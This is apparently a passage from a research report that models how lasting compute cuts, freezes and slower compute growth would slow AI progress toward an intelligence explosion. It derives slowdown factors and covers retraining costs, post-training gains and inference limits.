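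In a complete takeoff model, an error in *E* also affects the software forecast, because more capable AI does better research. Suppose AI does all the research, research difficulty β is 0.5, and AI research taste doubles once for every two doublings of effective compute. The company stops all training but keeps running experiments on a fixed number of chips. Under the multiplicative formula, each software improvement raises *E*, and therefore taste, by just enough to cancel the growing difficulty of research. Software efficiency *S* keeps tripling each year and reaches 27 times its starting level after three years. Under the flow-weighted formula, taste and research effort stay constant, and *S* reaches only 7 times its starting level in the same period.

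If taste responded slightly more strongly to effective compute, the multiplicative formula, *C* × *S*, would produce accelerating progress. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the fastest takeoffs in its simulations usually depend on acceleration from taste alone. With *C* × *S*, this acceleration can happen when the training flow is zero, in which case the simulated AI researchers would become superintelligent without any training.

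## How much slower progress becomes after a lasting cut

A company that loses most of its chips has fewer FLOP to train with and takes longer to find methods that make each FLOP more effective. But because it advances more slowly, it has more time to improve its software before it reaches any given level of capability, which makes up for part of the loss.

The slowdown factor, *N*, is the time a given gain in capability takes after a cut, divided by the time it takes on a comparison path. If the gain takes six years after the cut and one year on the comparison path, *N* is 6. Assume for now that the company cuts all its R&D compute by a factor of *k* and stays at the lower level. Training runs, experiments and automated researchers then each keep 1/*k* of their chips.

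### Frozen compute as the comparison

The comparison company starts on the same day with the same AI model and software, and it keeps all its chips but never adds any. *N* therefore measures how much worse a cut is than keeping compute constant. The difference between a cut and continued growth, which *N* does not measure, is much bigger.

Suppose that, until that day, training compute had grown fivefold and software efficiency threefold per year. If both trends continued, effective compute, *E*, would rise tenfold in ten months. With frozen compute, constant research effort and a research difficulty β of 0.3, the same gain takes a year and a half. After a tenfold cut with a compute elasticity ε of 0.65, it takes about ten years. Progress is then 6.8 times slower than with frozen compute (*N* = 6.8), but 12 times slower than if compute had kept growing. For a hundredfold gain, *N* is 6.0,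 and progress is 16 times slower than with continued growth.

A freeze is a reasonable comparison if takeoff lasts only months, because the company has little time to install new chips. At the 3.4-fold yearly growth that AI 2027 projected, its compute would less than double in six months. If takeoff lasts several years, most companies would add a lot of compute, so *N* understates how much a cut would slow their progress.

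After a company freezes its compute, its AI progress can speed up or slow down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call it "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI progress speeds up without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. They estimate that this happens if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores AI models on a common scale, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual gain has been 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it has been rising. Based on those estimates, a company that froze its compute today would gradually slow down, and one that cut its compute would progress several times more slowly than one that froze it.

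### Deriving the factor

The derivation compares the two companies at the same level of effective compute, which they reach on different dates. Let *x* be the cut company's software efficiency at that level divided by the frozen company's.

In the flow-weighted formula, *E* grows at the rate *T* × *S* ÷ *E*. The frozen company trains with *k* times as many FLOP per year, but each FLOP at the cut company is worth *x* times as much. Since *E* is equal, the frozen company's *E* grows faster by the factor

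*N* = *k* ÷ *x*, and so *x* = *k* ÷ *N*

Software efficiency grows at the rate *R* ÷ *S*^β. The frozen company has *k*^ε times the research effort. The cut company already has better software, so further improvements are *x*^β times as hard to find. The frozen company's software therefore grows faster by the factor

*k*^ε × *x*^β

In the long run, these two factors are equal. When the training flow is constant, *E* can keep growing only because software improves, so its growth rate settles into a fixed relation to that of software, and the relation is the same at both companies. Setting the factors equal and replacing *x* with *k* ÷ *N* gives

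*N* = *k*^ε × (*k* ÷ *N*)^β

and solving for *N* gives

*N* = *k*^((ε + β) ÷ (1 + β))

With β = 0.3 and ε = 0.65, the exponent is 0.73, so halving compute makes progress 1.7 times slower, a tenfold cut makes it 5.4 times slower, and a hundredfold cut makes it 29 times slower. After the tenfold cut, the company reaches each level of capability with software 1.9 times as efficient as the frozen company had at that level. It trains with a tenth of the FLOP, but each FLOP is 1.9 times as effective, so its effective training is 5.4 times smaller.

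If β is very large, software hardly improves, so the cut company needs as many FLOP as the frozen one. It gets them at a tenth of the rate, so *N* equals *k*. If β is close to zero, each software improvement is no harder to find than the last. The company can then make up for its missing training with better software, and only its slower research slows it down, so *N* equals *k*^ε.

The formula doesn't depend on how much AI speeds up research, as long as the speed-up depends only on capability. Let *A*(*E*) be that speed-up and *K* the experiment compute, so that research effort is *K*^ε × *A*(*E*). Dividing the equation for software by the equation for effective compute removes time:

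*S*^β × (change in *S* per unit of *E*) = *K*^ε × *A*(*E*) ÷ *T*

*A*(*E*) is the same for both companies at the same capability, so it cancels when we compare them, leaving the ratio *K*^ε ÷ *T*. A cut raises this ratio by a factor of *k*^(1 − ε). Integrating the left side gives *S*^(1 + β), apart from constants, so *x* approaches *k*^((1 − ε) ÷ (1 + β)), which leads to the same *N*.

The next table gives *N* for a tenfold cut, using the values of β and ε from the discussion of software research.

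| ε | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.40 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.65 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 0.78 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 7.6 |

The elasticity affects *N* more than research difficulty does. Moving down a column doubles or nearly triples *N*, while moving along a row raises it by 14% to 58%.

These are long-run values, and the slowdown is worse at first. On the day of the cut, both companies have the same software, so the cut company's *E* grows ten times more slowly. With β = 0.3, ε = 0.65 and constant research effort, the slowdown factor falls to 7.6 by the time *E* has doubled and to 5.8 by the time it has risen tenfold. The first tenfold gain therefore takes 6.8 times as long, which is more than the long-run factor of 5.4.

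### What the simulations found

The AI Futures Project tested the effect of a cut by replacing *C* × *S* in its AI Futures Model with the flow-weighted formula and drawing the uncertain inputs at random. *Plan A*, the project's 2026 list of open research questions, gives the resulting best guess that a tenfold reduction in compute makes the intelligence explosion, the stage in which AI improves itself, 6 times slower (80% interval: 3.5 to 8).

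In the simulations, the capability level at which the cut happens has little effect on *N*, which varies only from 5.2 to about 6 when all other inputs are at their median estimates. The derivation predicts this, because *E* doesn't appear in the final formula.

If the cut comes two years before AI can do all of a developer's coding, the median falls to about 5, because human programmers still do part of the work. The effect is modest, probably because much of the remaining progress toward superintelligence happens after AI has taken over the coding.

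The AI Futures Project attributes most of the spread to uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. The next most important input is the present-day elasticity ε, which is based on a poll of researchers. The rate of software progress enters the formula through β. If research inputs double each year, annual software growth of twofold, threefold and tenfold implies a β of 1, 0.63 and 0.30, respectively. With an ε of 0.65, a tenfold cut then gives an *N* of 6.7, 6.1 and 5.4. Faster software progress reduces the effect of the cut, but a fivefold increase in the estimated rate lowers *N* by only about a fifth.

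The formula therefore explains only part of the simulated spread. With an ε of 0.65, *N* can't fall below 4.5 for a tenfold cut, no matter how easy further software gains are. A long-run value of 3.5, the bottom of the interval, requires an ε below about 0.54, so some simulations must have a lower elasticity or depart from the formula in another way.

Better data from AI companies would narrow both uncertainties. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns include how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies and how research spending is divided among staff, data, experiments and AI labour. As a simple public example, they cite the training time needed to match GPT-2's performance, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold per year. GPT-2 is small by current standards, so this figure leaves out methods that help only at large scale.

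### Cutting only training or only experiments

A company or government may want to cut one use of chips and leave the others alone. The formula for this case is an extension derived here, not a published result. If training falls by a factor *k*₁ and experiments by a factor *k*₂, the same steps give

*N* = (*k*₁^β × *k*₂^ε)^(1 ÷ (1 + β))

In the long run, a *k*-fold cut to training alone slows progress by a factor of *k*^(β ÷ (1 + β)), and a *k*-fold cut to experiments alone slows it by a factor of *k*^(ε ÷ (1 + β)). Multiplying the two gives the factor for a cut to both. With β = 0.3 and ε = 0.65, a tenfold cut to training slows progress by a factor of 1.7, and a tenfold cut to experiments by a factor of 3.2.

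Cutting experiments does more lasting harm in this example because ε is larger than β. A company without its training chips can compensate with software. At equal capability, its software is 5.9 times as efficient as the frozen company's, and because β is low, those extra gains aren't much harder to find. A company without its experiment chips needs far more training FLOP to reach the same capability, because its software is only a third as efficient at that point.

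In the short run, the order is reversed, and a training cut slows progress more. It immediately makes *E* grow ten times more slowly, while a cut to experiments has no effect on the first day because the company can still train at full speed with the software it has. The next table shows how many times longer it takes to achieve gains of different sizes than with frozen compute, again assuming constant research effort and the growth rates above.

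| Tenfold cut to | *E* rises 10× | *E* rises 100× | *E* rises 1,000× | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and experiments | 6.8 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Training only | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Experiments only | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |

A government would therefore get more from restricting training if it wants to delay an AI model slightly better than today's, and more from restricting experiments if it wants to delay a much more capable one. Restricting both would have a much larger effect than restricting either alone.

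The long-run factor also leaves out a one-time delay from a training cut. Suppose software efficiency triples every year whatever happens, so β has no effect. The long-run *N* is then 1, meaning no long-run slowdown. But the company trains with a tenth of the FLOP, so its software must become ten times better before it can add effective compute as fast as the frozen company did at the start. At threefold growth, that takes 2.1 years. From then on, it follows the frozen company's path about two years behind.

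The delay builds up early. The frozen company takes 1.4 years to reach its first tenfold gain and the cut company takes 3.3, a gap of 1.9 years. For a hundredfold gain, they take 3.4 and 5.5 years, so the gap is only slightly larger, at 2.1 years. The ratio between the two times falls from 2.4 to 1.6 and keeps falling as the gains get larger. If β is positive, improvements become harder to find and the gap in years keeps widening, so *N* stays above 1.

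If the company moves its idle training chips to experiments, the long-run loss is smaller. In the earlier example, where the company cuts training from 10% of its chips to 1% and raises experiments from 35% to 44%, *N* falls from 1.7 to 1.5. The delay of about two years would also shrink somewhat, because software would improve faster.

### Whether a single elasticity is good enough

The derivation assumes that ε stays constant throughout a tenfold cut. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume this in their own models, and they expect elasticities to change as some inputs become scarce.

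In the AI Futures Model, ε changes little over a tenfold cut. If experiment compute and human coding labour have equal weight beforehand, ε rises from 0.33 to 0.36 by the end of the cut. Using the starting value throughout would give an *N* of 3.0 instead of 3.1. Treating ε as constant is therefore safe for one company at one time, although the right value rises towards 0.65 as AI takes over the coding.

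Historical evidence suggests that much useful research needs little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations that Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training a language model. For each one, he estimated how much compute researchers used to develop it, in total FLOP, and how powerful their hardware was. Half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total FLOP equal to GPT-2's training compute.

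If a company cut the H100s it uses for experiments from 8,000 to eight, a thousandfold reduction, and research effort only halved, ε would be 0.1 and a tenfold cut would give an *N* of about 2. But this reading assumes that all innovations are equally valuable, and a few large ones seem to account for most past efficiency gains. Barnett also found that, among innovations that used significant resources, requirements doubled every year.

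More importantly, a company under a cap on each project can still run a thousand small projects side by side and keep the ones that work, whereas a cut to its total would force it to give up most of those projects. Barnett's result is therefore better evidence about rules that limit the size of experiments than about ε. The AI Futures Project lists the effect of such rules as an open question and suggests that governments may have to limit total compute if the rules turn out to be weak.

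*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that researchers could keep improving AI models even if total compute suddenly froze, because some advances don't depend on the amount of compute. This supports the view that progress continues on the frozen path. It is weaker evidence for a low ε, since researchers under a freeze keep all their existing chips.

### Whether companies would cut everything equally

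A company can choose which work to give up, and the assumption of equal cuts rules this out. Tadepalli leaves the division of compute among its various roles to future research. The partial-cut formula gives a simple answer for the long run. At a given capability, *E* grows in proportion to

*T*^(β ÷ (1 + β)) × *K*^(ε ÷ (1 + β))

Progress is fastest when training and experiments share the chips in the ratio β to ε. With the values used here, training should get 32% of the chips that the two uses share. A company that gives 10% of all its chips to training and 35% to experiments is giving training 22% of the shared chips, and moving to the best split would speed up its progress by less than 2%. The best split doesn't depend on how many chips there are, so a company that had it before the cut gains nothing in the long run by changing it afterwards.

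Running experiments first and training later would still help the company, but the frozen company could do the same. With constant research effort, if each company devotes all its chips first to experiments and then to training, both arrive sooner and the long-run *N* is unchanged. Equal cuts therefore look like a mild assumption, at least for a company that planned well before the cut. The assumption matters more for a company that had been spending heavily on a use with little long-run benefit, since it could give up that use with little loss.

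### If labour can replace compute

The formula leaves out labour, apart from its effect on ε. If good researchers can make up for missing experiments, a cut slows progress less. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tried to measure how well they can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes, whereas a nearly fixed ratio would mean that each is of little use without the other.

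The 27 yearly observations lead to opposite conclusions depending on how compute is measured. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58 when compute was measured in FLOP, which means labour can easily replace compute. It was −0.10 when compute was measured by the number of experiments near the size of a frontier training run. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

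Neither result deserves much weight, because the paper relies on a single report of how much compute a company used for research. That report put OpenAI's research compute in 2024 at a third of what it spent on training, and the paper applies this ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption, so the second estimate could be badly wrong, according to the paper.

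The table shows how much a tenfold cut would slow progress at different elasticities if the human staff stayed the same. It gives compute and labour equal weight before the cut, leaves out the AI Futures Model's diminishing returns to each input, and uses a β of 0.3.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort left | *N* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 10% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 6.3 |
| 0.83 | 28% | 4.6 |
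| 1 | 32% | 4.1 |
| 2.58 | 46% | 3.1 |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers values between 0.83 and 1 most likely for AI research, which would put *N* between 4.1 and 4.6. Economists' estimates for other industries go below 0.5, but they usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and a tenfold cut is well outside that range. Davidson also doubts that research depends on near-frontier experiments, since the number of them the world can run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing software progress.

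Substituting labour for compute helps only if the labour remains after the cut. Human researchers remain, but AI researchers run on the same chips as the experiments. If AI does all the research and the company loses nine tenths of its R&D compute, labour and experiment compute both fall tenfold. In this simple version, research effort also falls tenfold, whatever the elasticity, so *N* is 10. The AI Futures Model includes diminishing returns, which make the loss smaller. With equal weights and a β of 0.3, *N* is 3.1 if humans do all the coding and 4.7 if AI does it.

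A lasting cut also gives researchers time to change what they work on. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, developers with abundant AI labour could turn to research that needs less experiment compute, a shift the model leaves out. Davidson similarly notes that, in the economy as a whole, studies covering longer periods find that labour and capital replace each other more easily, perhaps because companies invent new ways of working. A company with few chips would have a strong reason to do the same. If it lowered its ε from 0.65 to 0.4, the long-run slowdown from a tenfold cut would fall from 5.4 to 3.5.

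## Where treating AI progress as one continuous training run fails

Both formulations of effective compute treat a company's whole history as a single training run, in which every new FLOP adds to the same total, *E*, and nothing resets it. But companies sometimes set a model's weights aside and train a new network from scratch, so their earlier FLOP no longer count towards the newest model. Ignoring these restarts understates the harm of a spending cut, because rebuilding *E* takes longer on a smaller budget.

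Companies also improve models they have already trained, often with little or no extra training compute. The flow-weighted formula leaves out most of these gains, so it overstates the harm from a cut in training spending.

### What it costs to start again

Take the company from the earlier example, with a training flow of 10²⁷ FLOP per year, software efficiency that triples every year, and a flow-weighted *E* of 3.7 × 10²⁶. Suppose it discovers an architecture that can't use its existing weights. To match the old model, the new network has to build up the same *E* from zero. With a constant training flow, it reaches the following level after *t* years:

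*E* = *T* × (3ᵗ − 1) ÷ 1.10

The new network catches up in 3.7 months at full flow and in 18 months at a tenth of the flow. The slower run takes about five times as long, rather than ten, because software has more time to improve during it. Without software progress, the two times would be 4.4 months and 44 months.

The calculation assumes that the company can update its training recipe during the run. If the recipe is fixed once training starts, the company with the smaller budget finishes soonest by waiting 15 months for better software and then training for 11, for a total of 26 months. With the full budget, the company gains nothing by waiting, and the run takes 4.4 months. The company with the smaller budget could at least use its training chips to improve the old model while it waits.

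*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training an open language model with 32 billion parameters. Pretraining and two shorter stages that completed the base model took about 47 days, mostly on 1,024 H100s. On a tenth of the chips, the same work would take more than 15 months.

The next table shows the *E* of the company's newest model as a multiple of the starting *E*. When the value is below 1, the company keeps using the old model.

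| Training flow and restarts | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full flow, one continuous run | 5.9 | 21 | 65 |
| Full flow, new run every year | 4.9 | 15 | 44 |
| A tenth, one continuous run | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| A tenth, one restart on the day of the cut | 0.5 | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| A tenth, new run every year | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.4 |

A single restart lowers every later value of *E* by 1, the amount the company had on the day of the cut. That loss is large relative to *E* after one year but small after three. If the company starts a new run every year, it takes 21 months to get a model better than its old one. In the long run, yearly restarts lower *E* by a third at either budget but don't change its growth rate.

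Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about takeoff without a cut in training spending. Each time software efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally capable model with half the compute and in half the time. Forethought estimates that if the pace of progress would otherwise double after five software doublings, the need to retrain raises that to six.

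The old model can also reduce the compute needed for a restart by generating training data for its successor or acting as the teacher in distillation, though both take compute themselves. Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data with GPT-4o, a stronger model, accounted for about a quarter of the pretraining budget of phi-4, a small Microsoft model that relied unusually heavily on such data.

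### How often developers start again

Developers reuse a base model, the network that pretraining produces, for many months and across several releases. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) in 2024. DeepSeek then built V3, R1-Zero and R1 on that base, according to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models.

About a year after V3, DeepSeek was still working from a later version of the same base model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company replaced the attention mechanism with a sparse one, which takes much less compute to process long texts. DeepSeek didn't have to restart training to make this change to the architecture. It first trained only the new component, on 2.1 billion tokens, and then the whole network on another 944 billion, for a total of about 6% of the tokens in the original pretraining. The altered model performed about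 as well as its predecessor, so it had kept what it learned earlier.

A developer can even start from another company's weights. Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, began as Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. Such a company's *E* includes FLOP it never paid for. After a spending cut, it could keep up partly by switching to a better open model, as long as other developers kept releasing them.

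Developers still pretrain new base models from scratch. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first such model since GPT-4.5. The two were released about 14 months apart, in February 2025 and April 2026. The Olmo team also trained a new base. Its architecture closely followed that of Olmo 2, but the team had assembled new training data, so a developer may restart even without a new architecture.

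Some architectural changes are probably too fundamental to add to a model after training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists new connections between layers, a hybrid of two compressed attention mechanisms, and a different optimiser. Adding all of these to a trained model would be harder than adding sparse attention alone.

These cases suggest that well-funded developers train a new model from scratch about once a year or less often. A company that had lost most of its chips would have reason to wait longer, because extending its old model would take much less compute than restarting. The yearly restarts in the table are therefore a pessimistic case. The danger is greater if progress comes to depend on an architecture that can't use old weights, because the company could then no longer extend its old model.

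### Improving models that are already trained

Epoch AI lists o1 among the largest gains from further training. GPT-4o correctly answers 48% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and o1-high correctly answers 77%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o additional reasoning training, with less than 10% of the compute used for pretraining. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

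| Change | Gain | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-high | GPQA Diamond from 48% to 77%; hardest MATH problems from 50% to 95% | Probably under 10% of pretraining |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1-Zero | AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, from 10% to 71% | About 20% of pretraining |
| Olmo 3 Think to Olmo 3.1 Think | At least 4 points on AIME, 4 on logic puzzles, 20 on a test of following instructions | About 12% of pretraining's chip time |
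| Tools for o3, such as code execution | Clearly higher scores | None |

The Olmo figure comes from 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, or 4,700 chip-days, compared with 40,700 for the main pretraining run. Reinforcement learning's share of FLOP is probably smaller than its share of chip-days, since it tends to use chips less efficiently. Part of o1's gain also comes from computing for longer on each answer, which makes every use more expensive.

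The flow-weighted formula includes the FLOP that a company spends on reasoning training but gives them too little weight. Suppose pretraining used 100 units of compute at an efficiency of 1, and reasoning training used 10 units at an efficiency of 3. Under the formula, *E* rises from 100 to 130. If the improvement was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining, *E* should have risen to 1,000. The new method made much better use of what the model had learned in pretraining, so it also increased the value of the FLOP already spent there.

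This matters most for a company with little compute. At a tenth of its former compute flow, the company in the example needs six months for a reasoning run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4. A run the size of Grok 4's would take five years.

Further training raises the value of old compute more for some abilities than for others. The largest gains in the table are in mathematics and science, where a computer can often check the answer and reward the model automatically. DeepSeek gave V3.2 a post-training budget of more than 10% of its pretraining cost, and its reasoning matched GPT-5's. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the model still has less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and attributes this to fewer total training FLOP.

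Companies have also used up some of the gains that required little compute. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, far faster than compute for pretraining. Such growth is possible only while reasoning training is a small part of total training compute, and a company that had just lost most of its chips could not continue it.

### A formula between the two

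The multiplicative formula applies every software gain to all past compute, and the flow-weighted formula applies none. A simple mixture applies a share, *φ* (phi), which lies between 0 and 1:

change in *E* per year = *T* × *S* + *φ* × *E* × (growth rate of *S*)

The first term is new training at today's efficiency. The second raises the value of past training by part of the latest software gain. Solving the equation gives

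*E* = *S*^*φ* × ∫ *T* × *S*^(1 − *φ*) d*t*

Software efficiency is now the product of two factors. The first, *S*^*φ*, improves every model the company has, and the second, *S*^(1 − *φ*), applies only to FLOP the company spends after the improvement. If *φ* is 0.25 and *S* triples in a year, existing models gain a factor of 1.3 and new training gains a further factor of 2.3. Setting *φ* to 0 gives the flow-weighted formula, and setting it to 1 gives *C* × *S*.

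As long as training compute and software grow steadily, *E* grows at the same rate for every *φ*, so past trends in *E* don't show which value of *φ* is right. After a cut, *E* depends heavily on *φ*. The table uses the same tenfold cut as before, with software still tripling every year.

| Share *φ* | *E* after 1 year, a tenth of the flow | *E* after 3 years, a tenth of the flow | *E* after 3 years, no training |
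|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flow-weighted) | 1.5 | 7.4 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 14 | 5.2 |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 22 | 12 |
| 1 (multiplicative) | 3.5 | 40 | 27 |

Even when *φ* is 0.5, three years at a tenth of the flow gives a result much closer to the flow-weighted 7.4 than to the multiplicative 40.

The gap between Ho's guess of tenfold yearly software growth and the measured rates near threefold gives a rough estimate of *φ*. If post-training accounts for the whole gap, it contributes a factor of 3.3, about half of the total growth in orders of magnitude, so *φ* would be about 0.5. The true value is probably lower, because most post-training also takes new FLOP, which the first term already counts. A forecaster who uses the threefold rate should choose a *φ* nearer to zero, since that rate already leaves out much of the progress that helps existing models.

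With a *φ* of 0.25, the company has 30% more effective compute after three years than the flow-weighted formula predicts. One restart on the day of the cut would leave it with 13% less, and yearly restarts would leave it with 40% less. For a company that rarely restarts, the formula probably overstates the harm of a cut over a few years, though not by much. In the first year, a restart causes the larger error.

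The mixture doesn't change the long-run slowdown factor, *N*. At equal capability, a company that has cut its compute does *N* times less effective training per year than one with frozen compute, and its software improves *N* times more slowly. Both terms of the equation are therefore *N* times smaller for any value of *φ*. A larger *φ* only makes the initial slowdown milder and lengthens the time before the slowdown reaches *N*.

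Once AI does all the research, the difference between the extremes can be large even without a cut. Forethought modelled a company that had just spent 100 days training such an AI. In one version, every software improvement takes effect immediately, as better prompts and tools do. In the other, the company has to keep training, and each FLOP counts at the software efficiency of the day it was used. Software efficiency grows without limit after about 5 months in the first version and 16 in the second. Part of the gap arises because the company in the second version uses half of its compute for training, which leaves only half for research. Despite the title of Forethought's note, this model also adds new training to the old total rather than restarting from zero.

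### When training stops but inference continues

A company can also improve a finished model's performance by letting it compute longer on each task, which *GATE* represents with the inference factor *ι*^(1/*m*). By default, *m* is 2 and *ι* can't exceed 100,000, so extra inference can replace at most a 316-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI based the limit on earlier estimates of how far developers can trade one kind of compute for the other, and lets users set it between 1,000 and 10 million.

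The extra inference is expensive. If a task requires more training compute than the largest run used, *GATE* calculates its running cost as

runtime compute = minimum for the task × (training compute required ÷ largest run)ᵐ

A task that requires ten times the training compute of the largest run needs 100 times the minimum runtime compute, and a task that requires a hundred times needs 10,000 times the minimum. Beyond a factor of 316, no amount of runtime compute is enough until someone trains a larger model.

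If all training stopped, the list of tasks AI could possibly do would stop growing. *GATE* includes tasks on that list even if they are too expensive to be worth automating. Better software would still make more of them affordable, because each chip could do more useful inference.

Suppose a user always gives a task the same number of chips, which at first is just enough to meet the minimum. If software efficiency triples every year, *ι* can triple too, and the level of capability the user can reach grows by √3, or 1.7-fold, per year. The mixed formula gives the same growth for a *φ* of 0.5 with no training. This growth would stop after about ten and a half years, at the 316-fold limit. Actual progress would be slower, because *GATE* also assigns a higher minimum to harder tasks, and would end sooner, because developers already use some of this extra inference.

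A wealthy user could get the effect of a model trained with ten times the compute on a single task by giving that task 100 times as many chips, without waiting for better software. If a government halted training but not inference, the list of possible tasks would therefore stop growing, and the people who could pay for the most difficult tasks on it would get them done first.

Some of the benefit of better software would come as more AI labour instead of better AI. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that, once AI matches top human researchers, a tenfold gain from software could provide three times as many AI workers, each 1.25 times as fast and of substantially higher quality. Redwood Research calls the estimate speculative. A company that paused training could still use better inference software to run more workers at higher speed, but most of the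 improvement in quality would have to wait until training resumed.

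## Freezes, caps and the return of spending

Training compute can depart from its trend without a sudden, lasting cut. Growth could slow because data centres take too long to build. Governments could freeze compute at its current level or cap the share that companies use for research. A company that stops training may also start again a year later.

### When compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* predicts how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and compute also grew at a steady rate.

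The model has two equations. In the notation used so far, with *K* for experiment compute, they are

time horizon = *F*(*T* × *S*)

growth rate of *S* ∝ *K*^ε ÷ *S*^β

The first is a current-budget formula, in which the function *F* converts effective compute into task length. The second is the growth law for software, in which experiment compute is the only input to research. If *K* grows steadily for long enough, the growth rate of software settles at ε ÷ β times that of *K*.

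Since the time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, *F* must be a power law. Each 1% rise in effective compute then lengthens the horizon by the same percentage, γ (gamma). If training and experiments keep constant shares of the chips, the two equations combine into

growth rate of time horizon = γ × (1 + ε ÷ β) × growth rate of compute

Compute counts twice, once through training and once through experiments, so halving its growth rate halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

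The tests on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which a single slope fitted 30 data points well, also give a γ of about 0.45. At that value, ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The researchers measured Llama's horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

The same value of γ gives an estimate of software progress of 3.5-fold per year, because any growth in the time horizon that training compute can't explain must come from software. Unlike most estimates, this one includes post-training, but its 95% interval, 1.9 to 37, is too wide to show whether software efficiency grows about threefold or tenfold a year.

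The paper bases future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and then continues the final year's growth rate. It assumes that compute per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. In this projection, OpenAI's compute follows its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. As a result, AI that can complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them at 80% reliability arrives seven years later than on the old trend.

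Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens during the slow period. They are also longer if extra compute has diminishing returns. When the researchers allowed for the slight flattening in their data, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven.

The assumption that only experiment compute drives software progress matters more than the shape of the curve. Adding human researchers to the model barely changes the result. With a weight of about two thirds on labour and staff growing 1.6-fold per year, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. AI researchers would change it much more, because their contribution can grow while the number of chips stays the same. The paper explicitly excludes a takeoff driven by software alone, and its forecast applies only until such a takeoff begins.

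The model also ignores the time that software growth takes to adjust when compute growth changes. With an ε of 0.65 and fivefold yearly growth in experiment compute, half the adjustment happens in eight months. At half that growth rate it takes sixteen months, so the predicted delays are probably somewhat too long. If compute stops growing, software growth never settles at a steady rate. Taken literally, the formula then predicts no progress, but under the growth law software would keep improving at a falling rate.

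The choice between formulas for effective compute has little effect if the growth rates of compute and software both halve, so that effective compute grows 3.9-fold per year instead of fifteenfold. Growth in the current-budget figure slows immediately, while growth in the flow-weighted total slows gradually, leaving that total twice as high. At the slower growth rate, the difference equals only six months of growth.

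### Why growth may slow by itself

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow even if investors remained enthusiastic, because larger projects take longer. The lead time is the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. Epoch AI estimated how long the main constraint at each level of investment would hold a project up:

| Main constraint | Investment in compute | Lead time |
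|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

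Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors are also unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, since they don't know what it would earn. They will probably fund a smaller step, wait to see whether the resulting products earn a return, and then decide about the next one. Longer lead times make them wait longer at every step.

When Epoch AI made this argument, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold per year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Lengthening lead times would delay it to around 2035, which implies average growth of only 1.5-fold per year. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, the slowdown reduces annual growth in FLOP from 3.3-fold to 2.3-fold. Under the proportional rule, the time horizon would grow about 30% more slowly.

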